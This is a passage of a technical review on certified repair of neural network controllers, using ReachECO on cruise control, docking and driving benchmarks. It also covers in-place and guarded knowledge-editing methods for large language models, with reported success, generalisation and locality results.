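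5. ReachECO stops when the next step's boxes lie inside the current ones, which proves safety for unlimited time, or when it reaches a preset number of steps. It can also give up and return "unknown".

As it runs, ReachECO builds a losing set of states from which it has shown that every available action leads to a later failure. It treats any step into this set as a failure, which avoids long searches.

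The method terminates if there are finitely many cells and actions. Every constraint that a failure produces excludes the current controller, so each round leaves fewer candidates. Constraints that reach back to the first step are permanent, which prevents the search from cycling when it drops others. If the search tries every action and some controller passes the reachability checks, ReachECO is guaranteed to return a certified one. Kresse and colleagues call exhaustive search "largely aspirational" because there may be too many actions to try.

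### Three benchmarks

The first benchmark is adaptive cruise control, in which a car must not hit the vehicle in front. Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers, which crashed in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for unlimited time. Their average reward also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861.

The repair took about 2 seconds when ReachECO had the exact losing set. Without that set, a search that tried only full braking took about 19 seconds. On a smaller set of initial states, building up the losing set during the search cut the time from 163 seconds to 29.

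With the exact losing set, ReachECO changed the action in 8% of states. A loop that fine-tuned the same kind of controller on the verifier's counterexamples took 25 seconds and changed the action in 97%. A similar loop for ReLU controllers took 1,760 seconds and changed the action in 48%. The REASSURE patch changed it in only 1.2%, but it has no certificate. Kresse and colleagues note that this ReLU network was safer than their controllers before repair.

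The second benchmark, Docking2D, has a spacecraft approach a docking point under a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer. The proof runs for more than 850 steps, and no entrant in a 2025 verification competition had certified all of a smaller set of initial states. ReachECO certified three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes. One needed no repair, another needed changes in 5 cells, and the third, which was safe in only 76% of simulated runs, needed changes in 3,309. To save time on this benchmark, ReachECO resumed checking from the step where it had made the repair. Because a repair may also affect earlier steps, it then required a complete pass that needed no repairs.

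In the third benchmark, Car2D, a car drives around two obstacles. The original controller had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and certified the result. The simulated cars almost never visited some of those cells, so the changes may correct rare failures that the simulations missed, or they may only compensate for loose bounds in the reachability analysis.

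### What the repair costs in circuits

ReachECO adds the repair to the original circuit as a patch. For each changed cell, a guard checks whether the input is in that cell, and a small memory supplies the correction to add to the output. Outside the changed cells, the correction is exactly zero. The guard switches the correction on and off abruptly, but the controller's output already jumps from one cell to the next.

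The table counts six-input lookup tables, the basic logic units of the chip, including those that store the corrections. The cruise control figures are averages over five controllers:

| controller | cells changed | original circuit | patch | increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cruise control, exact losing set | 91 | 1,273 | 129 | 10% |
| cruise control, unsafe set only | 153 | 1,273 | 210 | 16% |
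| Car2D | 39 | 1,969 | 76 | 4% |
| Docking2D, first controller | 5 | 6,860 | 50 | 0.7% |
| Docking2D, third controller | 3,309 | 6,878 | 6,415 | 93% |

The 3,309 cells are less than a thousandth of a percent of all the cells, yet their patch is nearly as large as the controller. A patch for more than a few cells needs between one and two lookup tables per cell, so its size depends on how many cells change, not on how much of the state space they cover. Kresse and colleagues suggest looking for structure among the changed cells to make the patch smaller. A simpler patch, which changes every safe cell that could lead to an unsafe state whether or not the system ever reaches that cell, would need at least 120,000 lookup tables for the same controller.

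The patch runs alongside the controller and adds no delay. All the repaired circuits met the same 100 MHz clock target as the originals.

These benchmarks have between two and four state variables. ReachECO also requires a controller with finitely many cells, which an ordinary ReLU network doesn't have. Kresse and colleagues consider systems with more dimensions the most important remaining challenge.

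The usual alternative to repair is a shield, which monitors the controller for as long as the system runs and overrides unsafe actions. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) compares this with repairing and verifying the controller once after each change in the environment, such as a new obstacle. The method repairs the controller together with a certificate, a function that a verifier can check one step at a time to prove safety, and only within a chosen region. If the region was too small, sometimes no repair existed, and if it was too large, the computation became slow or ran out of time. When several obstacles appeared in turn, starting from the certificate of an already repaired region usually worked better than starting from the original certificate for the whole space.

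## Evidence from editing large language models

Large language models have billions of weights, too many for exact verifiers and most of the repair tools above. Engineers still need to repair them, often to correct or update a single fact, which researchers call knowledge editing. Some knowledge editors change the weights in place, while others leave them alone and add a memory with a guard. None of the editors below separates activations from values.

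Researchers evaluate edits to large language models with test scores rather than proofs. Success is the share of edited prompts on which the model gives the new answer, and generalisation is the share for rephrased versions of those prompts. Locality is the share of unrelated prompts on which the model still gives its original answer. Many tests use CounterFact, a collection of false facts for the editing method to insert.

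### How in-place editors rewrite a fact

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a feed-forward network. The first half of this network turns the token's numbers into a longer list, called the key. A weight matrix W then turns the key into an output, called the value. In Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, W has 14,336 × 4,096 entries, or about 59 million.

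*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an editor uses this structure to change the answer to "The president of the United States is".

1. It finds the parts of the model that most influence the answer. These are often feed-forward networks in early layers.
2. It runs the model on the prompt and records the key at the last token of the subject, "States".
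3. It uses gradient descent to find a value that would make the model give the new answer.
4. It changes W so that the recorded key produces the new value, while the outputs for a sample of other keys change as little as possible.

Step 4 has an exact solution because, for a fixed key, W's output is linear in its weights, as when repairing an output layer. But the value then passes through many non-linear layers, so an exact solution doesn't guarantee the right final answer.

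ROME (2022) requires the recorded key to produce the new value exactly. MEMIT (2023) balances the new facts against the sampled keys, edits thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit (2025) gives priority to the sampled keys and changes W only in directions those keys don't use.

AlphaEdit's approach protects only the sampled keys, much as a linear program protects only the inputs in its constraints. For example, suppose a matrix has two inputs and one output, and an edit must raise the output for the key (1, 1) by 1 while preserving the output for the key (1, 0). The smallest weight change that makes the edit is (0.5, 0.5), but it raises the output for (1, 0) by 0.5. AlphaEdit's approach would choose (0, 1), which leaves that output unchanged. However, this change raises the output for (0, 1), a key outside the sample, by 1 instead of 0.5.

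In a real model, the sampled keys may span the whole key space. Liu and colleagues assume in their stability proofs that they do, and every edit then changes the output for at least one sampled key.

The search in step 1 may matter less than it seems. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) reports a 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that editing layers the search had not picked often worked equally well.

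### Thousands of edits in a row

Facts change one at a time, so an editing method has to work on a model that it has already edited. ROME and MEMIT in their original form ignore the earlier edits. AlphaEdit adds the keys from earlier edits to the sample that it preserves. Liu and colleagues go further, and after each edit they compute the change to the original weights that best fits all the edits so far.

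They prove upper limits on how far the weights can drift under each approach, and use a one-weight model to show that the limits are tight. The target change for each edit is 1. An editor that ignores the earlier edits moves the weight by ½ every time, or 5,000 after 10,000 edits. An editor that preserves the earlier keys moves it by ½, then ⅓, then ¼, for a total of about 8.8. Solving for all the edits together moves it by just under 1. This is a worst case because the target is always a further change of 1, however far the weight has already moved.

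On Llama-3-8B with CounterFact, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after 2,000 single edits. Success fell sharply, and so did accuracy on an ordinary sentiment test. When MEMIT applied 10,000 edits at once, the model still worked. These are the results when Liu and colleagues applied their version of MEMIT to Qwen3-8B, one fact at a time, in percent:

| edits | success | generalisation | locality | general knowledge test |
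|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |

The general knowledge score barely changes, but locality falls by more than a fifth of its initial value. Locality is low from the start, probably because only the answers listed in CounterFact count, and even an unedited model often gives others.

Rounding errors also build up here, because the fastest way to compute the update reuses the result of the previous step. In 32-bit arithmetic, this fast version had a success rate of 81.2% after 10,000 edits, compared with 91.3% for the exact joint solution. Liu and colleagues report that their method takes 9 hours for 10,000 edits, compared with 15 to 28 hours for rival methods, but the 9 hours is for the fast version.

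*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) tested editing with real facts, using 506,035 questions and answers collected from changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts, between February and July 2024. ROME and MEMIT showed the same collapse within the first few hundred updates. Singh found that ROME had lost every edit by the 25th on two smaller models, while MEMIT kept all of its edits on one of them until the test ended. That test may have been too short for MEMIT to break down.

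The success of fine-tuning depends heavily on whether edits are made one at a time or in batches. In tests by Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning on one fact at a time scored zero on all measures after 300 edits. Thede and colleagues found that fine-tuning on tens of thousands of facts at a time matched or beat specialised editing methods at scale.

Facts about the same subject are harder still to edit, because they have nearly the same key and one matrix can't turn one key into two different values. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) introduces an editor for this case, but on Llama-3.1-8B the editor's overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

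### Protecting other abilities by leaving neurons alone

An in-place repair can also avoid the neurons that other abilities depend on. *AgentPatch* (Shao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) repaired a model made by merging three specialists built from the same 7-billion-weight base model. One specialist searches for information, one operates phone and computer screens, and one inspects images. The merged model lost the most ability at operating screens. AgentPatch only edits the merged weights and, despite its name, adds no module.

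AgentPatch starts with the weights that only the screen specialist had changed and moves them 15% of the way towards that specialist's values. Then it selects neurons:

1. It collects actions that the specialist got right on tasks where the merged model failed. It scores each neuron by how active it is during those actions, multiplied by the length of its outgoing weight vector, and keeps the highest-scoring ones.
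2. It scores neurons in the same way on behaviour that the merged model already gets right, in 22 groups. In every layer, it excludes the top 1% of neurons for each group.
3. It moves the weights of the remaining neurons 2% of the way towards the specialist's.

The exclusion cut 12,887 candidate neurons to 5,352. Average scores for the three abilities were:

| version | search | screens | images |
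|---|---|---|---|
| merged model | 47.0 | 38.5 | 78.0 |
| after the weight step | 51.0 | 39.8 | 77.7 |
| neuron step, nothing excluded | 47.9 | 36.3 | 78.4 |
| neuron step with the exclusion | 49.6 | 41.3 | 79.0 |

Without the exclusion, the neuron step made the model worse even at operating screens, the ability the step was meant to repair. With the exclusion, the model still scored 1.4 points lower on search than with the weight step alone. The exclusion limits which weights change, but the edited neurons still act on every input.

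The gains are small. The finished model completed about four more tasks than the merged model on each of the two screen benchmarks, which have 92 and 295 test tasks, and chance could account for much of that difference.

### Editors with a guard and a side memory

Editors that leave the original weights unchanged have counterparts to both parts of a patch module, the guard and the correction. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) introduced SERAC, the earliest of the five editors below. *MEMOIR* (2025) and Singh's editor, INLAY, are more recent.

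| editor | guard | correction |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC (2022) | a trained classifier judges whether a stored edit applies | a separate model answers, using the stored edit |
| GRACE (2023) | the prompt's activation lies close enough to a stored key | a stored activation replaces the original |
| WISE (2024) | a router chooses between the original weights and a side memory | the side memory computes the layer's output |
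| MEMOIR (2025) | the prompt's pattern of strong activations overlaps enough with a stored one | an added memory matrix contributes to the layer |
| INLAY (2026) | the prompt resembles a stored question much more than it resembles any other | the tokens of the stored answer get higher scores |

The guards in the table, unlike REASSURE's, rely on similarity or training, and researchers tune them on examples. For instance, *REPAIR* (2025) trains its router with a penalty that pushes apart the scores for edited and unrelated prompts.

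### Both designs after 10,000 edits

Liu and colleagues applied 10,000 CounterFact edits, one at a time, with each of six editors. Their in-place editor here was AlphaEdit with the joint solution. IKE puts worked examples of the edit into the prompt. The results for Llama-3-8B are:

| editor | success | generalisation | locality | seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in place | 92.5 | 71.4 | 20.8 | 0.32 |
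| GRACE | 100.0 | 13.8 | 21.6 | 0.55 |
| WISE | 97.2 | 22.5 | 15.8 | 0.38 |
| MEMOIR | 78.1 | 40.2 | 21.5 | 0.47 |
| SERAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.6 | 0.62 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 51.2 | 21.1 | 1.28 |

None of the edits took effect with SERAC, so its locality of 21.6% is probably close to the unedited model's score. The in-place editor scored 0.8 points lower than SERAC, and GRACE scored no lower.

GRACE therefore corrects little beyond the listed prompts, as REASSURE did on foggy digits. The in-place editor generalises far better and loses only a little locality, as APRNN did. On two older models, GPT-J and GPT2-XL, the in-place editor scored 61.5% and 59.4% on generalisation, while the best guarded editor scored 46.7% and 29.6%. WISE is an exception, because it lost 5.8 points of locality despite its guard and still generalised poorly.

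Liu and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves. SERAC's zero on all three models may come from the set-up, since some of its original tests used only ten edits. *HiEdit* (2026) reports a similar problem after 8,000 edits, where competing methods with high locality on CounterFact scored badly on success and generalisation, so locality, like drawdown, means little without the success rate.

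Rephrasing is also a narrow test of generalisation. RippleEdits tests whether an edited model gets the consequences of a new fact right and keeps other facts about the subject. When Singh ran it on Qwen2.5-7B, the unedited model scored 0.152, WISE 0.142, ROME 0.145, AlphaEdit 0.168 and INLAY 0.287. Looking up stored facts and adding them to the prompt scored 0.438.

This lookup method, called retrieval, also did best in the large test by Thede and colleagues. Models using it answered 78.6% of rephrased questions correctly, and inference took at most twice as long after half a million facts had been added. Retrieval helped little with questions that combine two facts, because it found both facts in only about 10% of cases.

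### Guards that miss and guards that misfire

When a guard misses a rephrased prompt, the original model answers and the repair has no effect. In Singh's test of 147 edits on GPT-J, GRACE scored zero because its guard rarely fired on rephrased prompts. WISE's software marked 141 of the edits as successful, but only 66.7% of the answers were right when the model had to choose between its memories while generating text. *When to Write and When to Suppress* (2026) reports that its own guarded editor did well on the original wording but was about 63% accurate on rephrased prompts.

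When a guard fires wrongly, it damages an answer that needed no repair. INLAY's guard did this 18.33% of the time on MQuAKE-CF, a set of questions that chain several facts. Recalibrating its threshold lowered the rate only to 18.22%. Raising another threshold from 0.85 to 0.97 changed nothing, because the guard's confidence in the wrong matches was already above 97%. The gap between the best match and the next best was a better signal. Singh trained a classifier that relied mostly on such gaps, and it raised accuracy by 15.9 points in two of the tests.

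Most of the damage in *EngramEdit* (2026) also occurred on prompts that activated updated entries. This editor stores updates as entries for short sequences of tokens, and an entry activates whenever its sequence appears in a prompt. The researchers tested 20,000 prompts about unrelated facts before and after 2,000 edits. Of the prompts whose answers went from right to wrong, 92.24% had activated an updated entry.

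Routing also gets harder as the memory fills. *HoReN* (2026) notes that a guard has to keep distinguishing between prompts while similar memories accumulate around them. Retrieval has the same difficulty, although it uses no guard. In tests by Thede and colleagues, its accuracy on rephrased questions about older facts fell with each large batch of new facts.

Many tests can't detect a guard that uses stored edits too often. Singh ran every available action on 1,689 questions from three test sets. Letting the unedited model answer was never the only correct choice, because every question concerned an edited fact. A perfect guard therefore did no better than a fixed rule that always used the stored edit. When Singh removed the relevant edit from memory for half the questions, a perfect guard beat the fixed rule by 4.2 points.

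Singh's conclusion that current benchmarks can't measure this decision at all is too broad. CounterFact also has prompts about neighbouring facts, on which the guard should not activate, and Singh reports scores on them elsewhere in the paper.

### Locality without a proof

The locality scores above come from samples of prompts, and most are based only on the model's top answer. If an editor had preserved all 20,000 answers in the EngramEdit test, we could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.015% of similar prompts go wrong. That bound would not apply to other kinds of prompt, such as long conversations or computer code.

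INLAY freezes the model's weights, which guarantees that its output is bit-for-bit identical to the original model's whenever its guard does not fire. Anyone can check whether the guard fires on a particular prompt by running that prompt.

Proving that the guard stays inactive on a whole set of prompts is much harder. The proof would first need a definition of the set, and "every prompt that has nothing to do with this fact" has no formal definition. INLAY's guard also depends on a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so the proof would have to cover that network.
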